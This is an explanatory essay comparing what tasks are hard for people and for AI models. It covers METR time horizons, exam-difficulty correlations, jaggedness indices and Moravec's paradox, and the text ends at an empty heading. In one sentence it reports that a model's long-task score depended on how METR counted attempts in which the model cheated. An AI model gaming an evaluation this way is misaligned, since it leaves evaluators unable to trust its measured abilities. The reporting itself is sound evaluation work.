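# Why AI Models and People Find Different Tasks Hard

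## What does it mean for a task to be hard for a person or for a model?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are good and bad at different things than people are. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, called the most famous problem in mathematics. Four days later Google DeepMind released a test of elementary questions, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) reported that none of 18 models from leading companies got every question right every time.

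Researchers have proposed several causes for this mismatch, including gaps in the training data, the form in which models receive text and images, and errors that add up over long tasks. Comparing these causes requires a definition of difficulty. Task difficulty is how often a given person or model fails a task, or how much time or effort success takes, so it always depends on both the task and whoever attempts it.

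### Difficulty for people

Exam designers usually measure difficulty by the share of people who succeed. If nine in ten candidates answer a question correctly, the question is easy for that group. The share depends on the group as much as on the question. For example, nearly every adult in Tbilisi can read a Georgian newspaper, but hardly anyone in Lisbon can.

Difficulty can also be measured by time. A job that takes a plumber all day is harder in this sense than one that takes ten minutes, though the plumber can certainly do both. People also call a task hard when it requires years of training, as heart surgery does, even if a trained surgeon performs it several times a week and rarely fails.

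These measures can disagree. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers on paper takes a hundred single-digit multiplications and then a long addition. A child who has learned long multiplication has all the training required, but even a careful adult will need several minutes and may well make a mistake. An experienced birdwatcher can name a bird from its song in two seconds, but only after years in the field. Which of these two tasks is harder depends on the measure. The opening contrast is striking partly because a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was hard by every measure and counting mugs is easy by every measure.

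Conditions matter too. With a pocket calculator that has a long enough display, the multiplication becomes trivial for almost everyone.

### Difficulty for models

The nearest equivalent for a model is the share of repeated attempts that succeed. A tester can start a model from exactly the same state each time, whereas a person remembers the question from earlier attempts. The model's answers still vary because it assigns probabilities to what could come next, and the software around it usually picks among those options partly at random.

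One success rate can support very different claims. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 97% of the time and its attempts are independent. In four tries, it has about a 99.9999% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.03⁴) and about an 88.5% chance of succeeding every time (0.97⁴).

Kelly and colleagues built their test around this difference. It has 544 questions in 136 families, each with four close variants of one task. The leading models can do these tasks, but not consistently. The five best answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try and scored 100% when one success in repeated tries was enough, but their average fell to 85.8% when every repeat and every variant had to be right. The best of them reached 92.4%. Faisal (2026) identified it as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

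The test doesn't measure how often models fail easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one model on a trial panel had got it wrong. It also relies heavily on pictures. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that visual errors made up 73% of the wrong answers, including misjudged positions or directions (31%) and miscounted objects (23%).

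The lenient figure matters when one good attempt is enough, as it can be in mathematics, where a checker can pick out that attempt from the failures. Alpöge released the Riemann proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify each step of an argument. Williams reported that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof-checkers. The strict figure matters for software that has to read thousands of signs a day with nobody watching.

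A success rate is also hard to interpret unless the tester states how much computing the model could use, which tools it had, and whether a person helped. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems ten problems and 24 hours, with no human input. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, used directly, solved seven of the ten for $36. ProofCouncil, a program built around the same model, solved nine for $1,888. Two problems that were too hard for the model when used directly were therefore solvable with the same model at about fifty times the cost.

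The success rate falls sharply on harder problems. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models on 68 open problems chosen from a collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the other four models solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom wanted to count failures as well as successes. They cite a 2026 lecture in which the mathematician Terence Tao objected that AI results in mathematics mostly reach the public without the number of attempts, the cost or the amount of human guidance.

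The Riemann proof settles the problem and shows what a mathematician and a model can do together, but it doesn't show how often Claude would succeed alone. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search from a simpler mathematical setting towards the final one and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

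### How developers make a language model

A language model receives and produces text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Software turns each token into a list of numbers, and the model performs a very long series of arithmetic operations on those numbers. The results depend on the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had about 175 billion parameters.

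Pretraining is the first stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Given a passage, the model outputs a probability for every token that could follow. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* gives the example of the unfinished sentence "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he". A well-trained model gives a high probability to "deserved" and a very low one to "grapes".

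The program then looks up the token that came next in the text and computes an error, normally the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave that token. If "deserved" had a probability of 0.2, the error is about 1.6; at 0.5 it would be about 0.7. The back-propagation algorithm works out how a small change in each parameter would alter the error, and the program shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces it. It repeats this across web pages, books, transcripts and any other text the developer can collect. The model learns grammar and chemistry without anyone entering them by hand, because they help to predict text, and it gets the most practice at whatever appears most often in the text.

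A pretrained model only continues text, so developers train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. They pay people to compare several answers to the same request, and use those preferences to adjust the model's parameters. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and the training program strengthens whatever led to good results. Metz (2026) explained in *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate* that reinforcement learning works well in mathematics and programming, where an answer is right or wrong and code passes or fails its tests.

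Many current models produce written reasoning before their final answer. Every token a model produces becomes part of its input for the next one, so the model can write down a partial result and use it later, much as a person uses scratch paper. The amount of written reasoning is one of the settings that change a model's success rate, but Kelly and colleagues found that increasing it helped far less with pictures than with text and symbols.

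A model becomes an agent when software lets it take a series of actions with tools to reach a goal. The model outputs a command, such as code to run. The software runs the code and adds the result to the model's input, and the model outputs its next command. A person who struggles with a job on Monday is usually a little better at it on Tuesday, but a model's parameters ordinarily stay the same during and between tasks unless its developer trains it further. Notes saved from earlier work can partly make up for this.

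### Why the two orderings can differ

A difficulty ordering ranks a set of tasks from easiest to hardest for a particular person, group or model. There is no strong reason to expect people and models to have the same ordering, because they have different experience, inputs and limits.

Another question from the DeepMind test illustrates all of this. The task is to list the color of the third letter of each word in a picture of a neon sign. A person has a lifetime of experience looking at things, sees the sign directly, and can look back at it as often as necessary. A model works from numbers computed from the image, and its experience comes from the data that its developer collected. In a mathematical proof, the model can easily have the advantage. It has trained on more text than any mathematician could read and can work through the night, while the mathematician gets tired and can hold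 only a few things in mind at once.

Tests written for people rely on assumptions about the people taking them. In an example from The Yale Review, the designers of the bar exam could assume that no candidate had memorized large parts of the internet. A good score therefore suggests that a person has other abilities a lawyer needs, but it may not suggest the same about a model. The inference works for people because their abilities tend to go together. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI who coined the term "jagged intelligence" in 2024, wrote in a post quoted by Metz that people's knowledge and problem-solving skills are highly correlated and improve together from birth to adulthood. Models, he wrote, do some things extremely well and fail badly at others, and it is not always obvious which are which.

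No single person is equally good at everything, so Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, compare models with groups of people. They call a model's capability profile jagged if its pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs markedly from the human pattern. By this definition, a model that is worse than people at every task by the same margin is perfectly smooth. Moravec's paradox, an older idea, is the stronger claim that tasks that are hard for people are easy for machines, and vice versa.

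To measure jaggedness, Morris and colleagues subtract the human average on a task from a model's score, then divide by the human standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores spread. They limit the result to between −3 and 3 so that one vastly superhuman score doesn't dominate the index. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these adjusted scores across all the tasks. Their example uses two of Google's models and two tests: AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 15 questions (human average 6.24), and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles (human average 64.2%).

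| Model | AIME 2025: score and distance from human average | ARC-AGI-1: score and distance from human average | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 (+1.99) | 41% (−1.02) | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 (+2.29) | 75% (+0.47) | 0.91 |

Two tests are far too few to characterize a model, and Morris and colleagues offer the figures only to illustrate the method. Still, the figures show how much a model's profile depends on the people it is compared with. The mathematics average comes from an expert group, since students have to qualify for AIME. Compared with ordinary adults, the same model would be much further above average in mathematics, and its profile would look more jagged.

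The table also shows how quickly an ordering goes out of date. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored well below the human average on the visual puzzles, and its successor scored above it. Metz describes how the software engineer Anuradha Weeraman told several chatbots that he needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 meters away, and asked whether he should walk or drive. They told him to walk. Metz wrote that by April 2026, many of the weaknesses people had pointed out in 2024 and early 2025 had disappeared.

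*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) calls the boundary between tasks that suit a model and tasks beyond it a "jagged technological frontier", because tasks on either side could look about equally difficult. The paper reports an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom used OpenAI's GPT-4. On 18 tasks that suited the model, consultants who used it finished 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster than those who didn't. On one task that the researchers had picked because it was beyond the model, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct answer.

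Safety testers also care where that boundary runs, because they cannot let a model carry out a real attack to find out whether it can. Instead, they use proxy tasks, which are safe tasks that stand in for the harmful step, and infer from the results what the model could do in the world. That inference is uncertain even for harmless work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

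## How well does difficulty for people predict difficulty for models?

Testers who use a model's performance on one task to infer what it could do on another need to know which task is harder for the model. They usually start from which task is harder for people, and this works only to the extent that tasks have the same order of difficulty for people and models.

### Measuring the agreement

The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Suppose people rank five tasks from easiest to hardest. If a model finds their easiest task the hardest but ranks the other four in the same order as they do, the correlation is 0.

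| Task | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank for people | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Rank for the model | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Squared difference | 16 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 20. For n tasks, the correlation is 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n × (n² − 1)). For these five tasks, that is 1 − (6 × 20) / (5 × 24) = 0.

Only one task is out of place here, yet the correlation is 0, which would normally suggest that the two rankings are unrelated. With 100 tasks, if the model again differs from people only in finding the easiest one hardest, the correlation is 0.94. So a single odd task can produce a low correlation, and a model can fail completely at something people find trivial even when the correlation is high.

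The measure also works only if the model fails some questions. If difficulty means how often a model fails, then the questions on a test can't be ranked by difficulty for a model that answers them all correctly.

### Human time and success on software tasks

The best evidence of agreement comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a paper from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The paper uses 170 tasks from software engineering and machine learning research, which take people from one second to 30 hours. One of the shortest is to pick out which of four files is a shell script. A typical one-hour task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, after working out the rules from examples. One eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing financial trades run 30 times faster.

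METR paid skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, except for 21 tasks whose lengths the researchers had to estimate. They then ran each of 16 models about eight times on each task. The models' average success fell steadily as human time rose, and a straight line fitted to the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in success.

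That is a strong relationship, but it is strong partly because the tasks vary so widely. Almost any measure of difficulty would separate naming a file type from a day of engineering. Averaging over 16 models also strengthens the relationship by smoothing out the peculiarities of each one.

Kwa and colleagues used the relationship to define a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human time, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. They fit this curve to each model's results:

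probability of success = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the time a person takes to do the task, and h is the model's time horizon. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the expression in the brackets is zero, so the model's probability of success is 50%. β sets how quickly that probability falls as tasks get longer. It may fall because longer tasks have more steps that can go wrong.

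METR's follow-up, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), reports an average β of roughly 0.6 on these tasks. At that value, a model with a two-hour horizon would complete about 65% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks. It would reach 80% only on tasks that take people about 24 minutes or less. The horizon describes task difficulty, and the model usually finishes much faster than a person would.

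The horizon of OpenAI's models rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. Over those six years, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months.

### Tasks of the same length

A model's horizon is the length of task, measured in human time, at which it succeeds about half the time, but its chance of success is not about half on every task of that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third and never solved another third. Its results varied between attempts only on the rest. Its 50% success rate came largely from a mixture of tasks that were easy for it and tasks that were beyond it, and the two kinds could not be distinguished by how long they took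 people.

The link is also weaker for some task lengths than for others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models, letting the data determine the shape of the relationship between human time and difficulty for models. Difficulty for models hardly rose between about two and 30 minutes of human time, but rose roughly as METR had assumed outside that range. Going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

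Task length doesn't fully explain which tasks models find hard. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks on 16 "messiness" features, such as whether the task is novel or the environment changes while the model works. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. When the researchers read through failed attempts, they also noticed that models struggled when they had to seek out information or got no feedback on whether they were on the right track.

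Another problem is that people take different amounts of time on the same task. METR had outside contractors fix problems in its own software, and they took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained it. The models' success rates fit the contractors' times, but were lower than the maintainers' times would have predicted. This makes sense, because a model also starts without knowing the software. So a "two-hour task" is one that takes a newcomer two hours, and someone who knows the software may finish it in ten minutes.

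Human time also leaves out failed attempts. In the two sets of longer tasks, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded, and the original method ignores the rest. Many of the failures happened for reasons that wouldn't affect a model, so it isn't obvious how to count them. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that including them raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were systematically wrong by as much as individual people differ, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The estimated rate of progress is much more robust, since the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

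### The latest horizons

In 2026, METR began to run out of tasks that were long enough. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks, and many of the human completion times for them were guesses. In May, METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

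In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model's horizon depended heavily on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) gives a horizon of 11.3 hours if those attempts count as failures and more than 270 hours if they count as successes.

In November, METR published a new version that adds much longer tasks, with estimates of how long they take people (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

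All these figures assume that the model can write out its reasoning and use tools. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates horizons for models that have to answer without written reasoning ("CoT" stands for chain of thought). Under that restriction, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes on 43 benchmarks from various domains. The benchmarks differ from METR's tasks, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap between minutes and hours is large enough to matter. Working without scratch paper makes only some tasks harder for people, and the same is probably true of models, though the affected tasks may be different.

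### Exam questions

Exams seem well suited to comparing people and models because thousands of students have already taken them. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) used questions from the US medical licensing exam, a Cambridge English reading test and the SAT, an American college admissions test. They used students' results to measure how hard each question was for people.

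In their main experiment, Li and colleagues showed more than 20 models each question with its correct answer and asked how hard it would be for students. The models' rankings correlated with the students' results at only 0.28 on average, and the models agreed more with each other than with the student data. A later study, *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), also found that models had trouble spotting the hard questions, and that the recent GPT-5.4 tended to underestimate difficulty.

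These results concern how hard models judge questions to be for students, not how often the models fail them. The two can differ, since an excellent mathematician can be a poor judge of what confuses a 16-year-old. Li and colleagues also checked whether a model gave higher difficulty ratings to the questions it later got wrong, and found that the ratings predicted its errors only slightly better than chance.

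A separate analysis did measure actual failures. It had 21 models answer the questions without seeing the solutions, then ranked the questions by how hard they were for the models as a group.

| Exam | Rank correlation with difficulty for students | Hardest third for students: share that over 90% of models solved | Easiest third for students: share that most models failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical licensing | 0.13 | 70.4% | 0.0% |
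| Cambridge reading | 0.31 | 22.1% | 0.4% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.30 | 25.5% | 0.0% |
| SAT mathematics | 0.39 | 32.2% | 1.3% |

The correlations are low, but the other two columns show that nearly all of the disagreement comes from the many questions that were hard for students and easy for models. Hardly any questions that students found easy were hard for most models.

The correlation is weakest on the medical exam, where more than 90% of the models solved about three quarters of the questions, so the ranking depends on a small number of mistakes. A low correlation like this mostly reflects how good the models are and is weak evidence about whether they find strange things hard.

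Results from older models support that reading. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, cite an earlier experiment in which the answers of GPT-3.5, a much weaker model, gave nearly the same difficulty ranking as people's answers, with a correlation of 0.87. Their own experiment used 15 fraction problems that 536 schoolchildren had taken. When they asked Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash to answer as a typical student would, the correlation was 0.24. When they told it which of five skills, such as borrowing from a whole number, each imaginary student had and lacked, the correlation rose to between 0.86 and 0.90. This suggests that the human ordering comes largely from which skills students are missing, and that there is no reason to expect a model that has all five to share it. It isn't evidence about which fraction problems the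 model itself finds hard, because the model was imitating students.

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Lexin Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested three families of models, including OpenAI's GPT models up to GPT-4. They used five kinds of task, among them addition, anagrams and science questions, and estimated human difficulty from features such as how many digits a person has to carry. Within each kind of task, models failed more often as human difficulty rose. But even on the easiest questions, people couldn't simply trust the answers. Newer models had improved mainly on the hard questions, and were more likely to give a wrong answer where older ones had avoided answering. None of those models is current, and the very low failure rates on easy exam questions a year later suggest that models now fail less often on easy text questions.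 The coffee mugs in Google DeepMind's test show that they still fail on easy questions about pictures.

### Marking children's answers

*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) found that how hard a question was for people to mark did not predict how hard it was for language models. The paper combined 890 results from studies in which models marked short answers written by children. Hardy measured difficulty for people by how well human markers agreed with one another, and difficulty for models by how well the models agreed with the humans. The estimated effect was 0.00, and some of the questions that people marked most consistently were among the hardest for the models.

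All 890 results come from the same ten questions, though, and the 95% interval for the effect runs from −0.27 to 0.28, so a modest link in either direction is possible. Disagreement among markers is also an unusual kind of difficulty. It often means that the marking instructions are vague, which doesn't affect a model in the way that a seven-year-old's spelling might. The type of question did predict the models' performance. They agreed less with human markers on reading questions, where the marker has to interpret what the child meant, than on science questions.

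### Comparing different kinds of task

The comparisons so far have been within one kind of work. METR's follow-up applied the time-horizon method to nine existing benchmarks, and the gaps between domains were far larger than most gaps within a domain. In mid-2025 the best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more in software, mathematics contests and science questions. The horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer through its screen, as an office worker does.

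Suppose a model has a 100-minute horizon for software and a two-minute horizon for using a computer's screen. On METR's curve, with β at 0.6, among tasks that take a person an hour, it would complete about 61% of those in software and about 5% of those on a computer's screen.

Some of that gap may be superficial. OSWorld, which introduced one of the computer-use benchmarks, traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. But models also did badly on WebArena, where they received web pages as text and didn't have to aim a mouse. The comparison is also rough, because many of the benchmarks had only estimated human times, and METR had to assume the value of β where it lacked detailed scores. Even an error of a factor of three, though, would only reduce a fiftyfold gap to about seventeenfold. In January, METR (2026) still described horizons as differing between domains by orders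 of magnitude.

Even within a domain, a plausible measure of human effort can fail to predict difficulty for models. Longer problems were clearly harder for models in competitive programming, but video length made little difference in tests of video understanding. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR's explanation is that a longer video doesn't add steps to the question. People who can fast-forward might not find longer videos much harder either. In freelance programming jobs, the success of OpenAI's o1 had no significant link to what the client had paid.

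A rank correlation can't express how far apart two domains are, because it only uses the order of the tasks. The jaggedness index from Morris and colleagues uses distances:

J = √(Σ(zᵢ − z̄)² / N)

zᵢ is the model's distance from the human average on task i, in human standard deviations (at most 3 either way), z̄ is the average of those distances, and N is the number of tasks. With two tasks, J is half the gap between the two distances, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's distances of +1.99 and −1.02 gave an index of 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro's index was lower because the model had improved more on the visual puzzles than in mathematics.

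The index is very sensitive to failures on tasks almost everyone can do, because people's scores on them hardly vary. If 99% of people answer a question correctly and a model does so 70% of the time, the model is about 2.9 standard deviations below the human average. If 50% of people answer correctly and the model does so 21% of the time, the gap is still 29 percentage points but only about 0.6 standard deviations. Anyone using the index should first decide whether they want that weighting, which seems right for a robot crossing a road but excessive for a chatbot that miscounts letters.

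METR's November update adds a domain where success is hard to check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models from the same period can finish a week of software work.

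Gaps between domains can close very fast. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that when the ARC Prize Foundation released the games in March 2026, people could solve every one and the leading models scored under 1%. The scoring compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people need, so a model that finds the solution by chance after many extra actions gets little credit.

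Eight months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), Mowshowitz gives 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 with the standard setup. The games were as easy for people in November as in March, so their difficulty for people could not have predicted either the first score or the last. ARC-AGI-3 is an extreme case, since its designers were looking for things that people can do and models can't.

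A tester who knows that a model completes most one-hour programming tasks can reasonably expect it to fail more of the eight-hour ones, although some of those will be easy for it. The tester can infer very little from this about how the model would do at an hour of filling in forms on a screen, or an hour of deciding which experiment to run next, and would need recent results from the new domain to predict that.

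## Does Moravec's paradox explain what machines find easy and hard?

Long before language models, AI researchers had noticed that machines' strengths and weaknesses were almost the reverse of what they had expected. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, described this pattern in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that it was fairly easy to get a computer to perform like an adult on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old.

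That is Moravec's paradox in its original form. The broader version common today, that tasks hard for people are easy for machines and vice versa, is much easier to refute.

### Moravec's argument

Moravec worked on computer vision in the 1970s, when computers were much better at mathematics than at vision. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976), he described a program that did algebra and calculus better in many ways than most people experienced in those fields. Vision programs of the time could do only very simple inspections, such as deciding whether there was a screw at the end of a shaft.

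Moravec's explanation was that the computers were far too slow. He estimated that the human visual system applies 10,000 simple operations, such as detecting edges, to a million-point image every second. The PDP-10, the standard computer in AI research, needed at least 160 seconds to apply one such operation to an image that size, so it was 10,000 × 160 = 1.6 million times too slow. He then lowered his estimate to about 100,000 times, because a computer might not have to apply every operation to every part of the image. Algebra needed so few steps that even a slow computer could do it well.

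*Mind Children* added a reason why this surprised people. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has refined the parts of the brain that do it. Abstract thought, by Moravec's estimate, may be less than 100,000 years old. Seeing and moving happen quickly and unconsciously, so they feel effortless however much computation they take, while abstract thought feels hard because the brain is bad at it. How hard a task feels to a person is therefore a poor guide to how much computation a machine would need to do it.

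Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, had made a similar point in 1986, writing that "we're least aware of what our minds do best." This was a problem for programmers because people can list the steps of long division, which can then be turned into code, but nobody can list the steps they use to recognize their sister.

In Moravec's later account, *Ripples and Puddles* (2000), calculation is hard for people because most of the effort goes into suppressing other brain activity. A clerk doing arithmetic has to ignore the noise down the hall, the feel of the chair and any family worries, although this kind of alertness kept our ancestors alive. Small errors also matter more in arithmetic than in foraging, since one missed digit can ruin a whole calculation, while a forager who drops a berry loses only that berry.

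### Erdil's version

Ege Erdil, a former researcher at Epoch AI, argues in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024) that natural selection refines a skill heavily only if the skill is both old and very useful for survival and reproduction. He uses communication to show that age alone isn't enough. Basic communication is very old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Being good at communicating gives an animal little advantage if the animals around it are bad at it.

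Erdil also argues that evolution can have passed on only a limited amount of information. Moravec wrote that the brain encodes a billion years of experience. By Erdil's figures, the human genome holds about 400 megabytes, while the brain's connections hold around 100 terabytes, or 250,000 times as much. Genes therefore can't specify the strength of each connection. Evolution must have refined the brain's layout, basic instincts and way of learning, and each child still has to learn most of the details.

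Erdil's most useful addition is an explanation of why heavily refined skills look easy. He thinks people judge a task's difficulty by how far the best performers are ahead of everyone else. Long natural selection leaves little variation in a skill, so nearly everyone can cross a room without falling over and nobody does it ten times better than average. One mathematician can easily produce ten times as much research as another, so mathematics looks harder than walking, even if walking takes more computation.

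He predicted from this that the wider the gap between the median person and the best people after equal training, the sooner AI will automate the task. Automation should also come sooner if a model can train on far more examples than a person sees in a lifetime. He expected AI to take on the abstract parts of mathematics and science, software engineering, novel writing and parts of senior management before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons.

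### Limits that affect people more than models

Many tasks are hard for people because of limits on memory, time and stamina that affect a model much less, and this is a simpler explanation for some of the mismatch.

People can keep very little in mind at once. The psychologist Graeme Halford and colleagues proposed in 1998 that adults can relate only about four variables at a time. Someone comparing clauses in a long contract has to keep turning back, whereas a model can have the entire contract in its input. People also read slowly. Erdil notes that many language models can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer complex questions about them with reasonable accuracy. At 250 words a minute, a person would need more than three hours just to read the text.

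People get tired, too, and they have to study one field at a time. A question that combines patent law with organic chemistry is hard for people mainly because very few have trained in both. A model's pretraining covers both fields, though not equally well.

A person can also make only one attempt at a time, while a developer can run many copies of a model at once. If each attempt at a problem has an independent 1% chance of success, 500 attempts have a 99.3% chance of producing at least one success (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰). A mathematician who spent a month on each attempt would need over 40 years to make that many. Running many copies helps only if a successful attempt is easy to recognize, which is often not the case outside mathematics and programming.

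Behavioral economists have long used tedious tasks to make volunteers exert real effort in experiments. *Artificial Effort* (2026) gave such tasks to 23 models. The models averaged 100% on addition and 97.6% on finding pairs of numbers with a given sum, but they struggled to count the zeros in a large grid. People find counting zeros hard only because it is boring, so tasks that are hard for that reason aren't always easy for models.

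Models are also limited by doing roughly the same amount of arithmetic for each token they produce, whether the token is an obvious "the" or the answer to a difficult sum. For GPT-3, this is about two operations per parameter, or 350 billion in total, arranged in 96 layers that each work on the results of the layer before. A person can think for longer before answering a hard question, but a model that has to answer immediately can't, so it may be unable to do a calculation with too many steps that depend on one another. Written reasoning removes much of this limit because each extra token brings another pass through all the layers. The limit probably helps to explain why GPT-5.5's time horizon was only about three minutes when it had to answer without written reasoning.

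### Problems with many interacting factors

Written reasoning may not remove every limit of this kind. In *Evaluating Relational Reasoning in LLMs with REL* (2026), Lukas Fesser, Ada Fang, Yasha Ektefaie and colleagues, mostly from Harvard University and its Kempner Institute, studied how many things a model can relate to one another at once. They define a problem's relational complexity as the smallest number of independent items a solver must consider together in one step. They wrote puzzles in which they could vary this number separately from the puzzle's length, and gave them to Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2.

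One set of puzzles shows a grid of numbers with one missing and offers eight possible answers, so guessing succeeds 12.5% of the time. When each number was the previous one plus a fixed amount, the models answered about 91% correctly even on 30-by-30 grids. When every row contained the same numbers in a different order, Claude and Gemini did no better than guessing on grids of that size. When the last number in each row came from adding and subtracting all the others, only GPT-5.2 beat guessing on a nine-by-nine grid, answering 21% correctly.

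Grid size alone didn't cause the failures. In two kinds of three-dimensional puzzle, the missing number depended on four or five others, however large the grid was. The models did better on larger grids, which gave them more examples of the rule. When the missing number depended on four others, accuracy rose from 56–64% on the smallest grids to 77–87% on the largest.

In the biology puzzles, the models received DNA sequences and a family tree, and had to name every species in a group that had independently acquired the same stretches of DNA. Average accuracy fell from 35% when the group had four species to 1% when it had 25. Group size explained more of the variation in accuracy than prompt length or any other factor the researchers measured.

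That fall doesn't by itself show that species are harder to find in larger groups, because an answer counted as correct only if it named exactly the right species. If a model had a 77% chance of finding each species regardless of group size, it would find all the species in a group of four about 35% of the time (0.77⁴), but all the species in a group of 25 only about 0.15% of the time (0.77²⁵).

The attempts to help the models are better evidence of a real limit. When Fesser and colleagues let the models reason for up to 16,384 tokens instead of 4,096 on two of the number puzzles, accuracy rose by only about two or three percentage points. Instructions that broke the biology task into steps raised accuracy from 45% to 65% with four species, but made no difference with 25. The researchers conclude that current models have intrinsic difficulty with many-way interactions.

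Their own reading of the failures suggests another cause for at least one puzzle. When every row held the same numbers, Claude often kept switching between several possible rules until it ran out of tokens. If it settled on a rule, it usually chose the right one and almost always found the missing number. A person with a pencil could solve that puzzle by crossing off the numbers in another row one at a time, without relating 30 things at once. So a puzzle's relational complexity depends partly on the solver's method.

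The study also had no human participants. The Kempner Institute's summary, *New Study Sheds Light on the Kinds of Reasoning Tasks* (John, 2026), describes tasks in the study as relatively simple for people. That may be true of the smaller number grids, but a typical biology puzzle has 50 sequences of 1,000 letters each. If Halford is right that people can relate about four variables at once, many of these puzzles are probably hard for people too.

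### The tasks that nobody discusses

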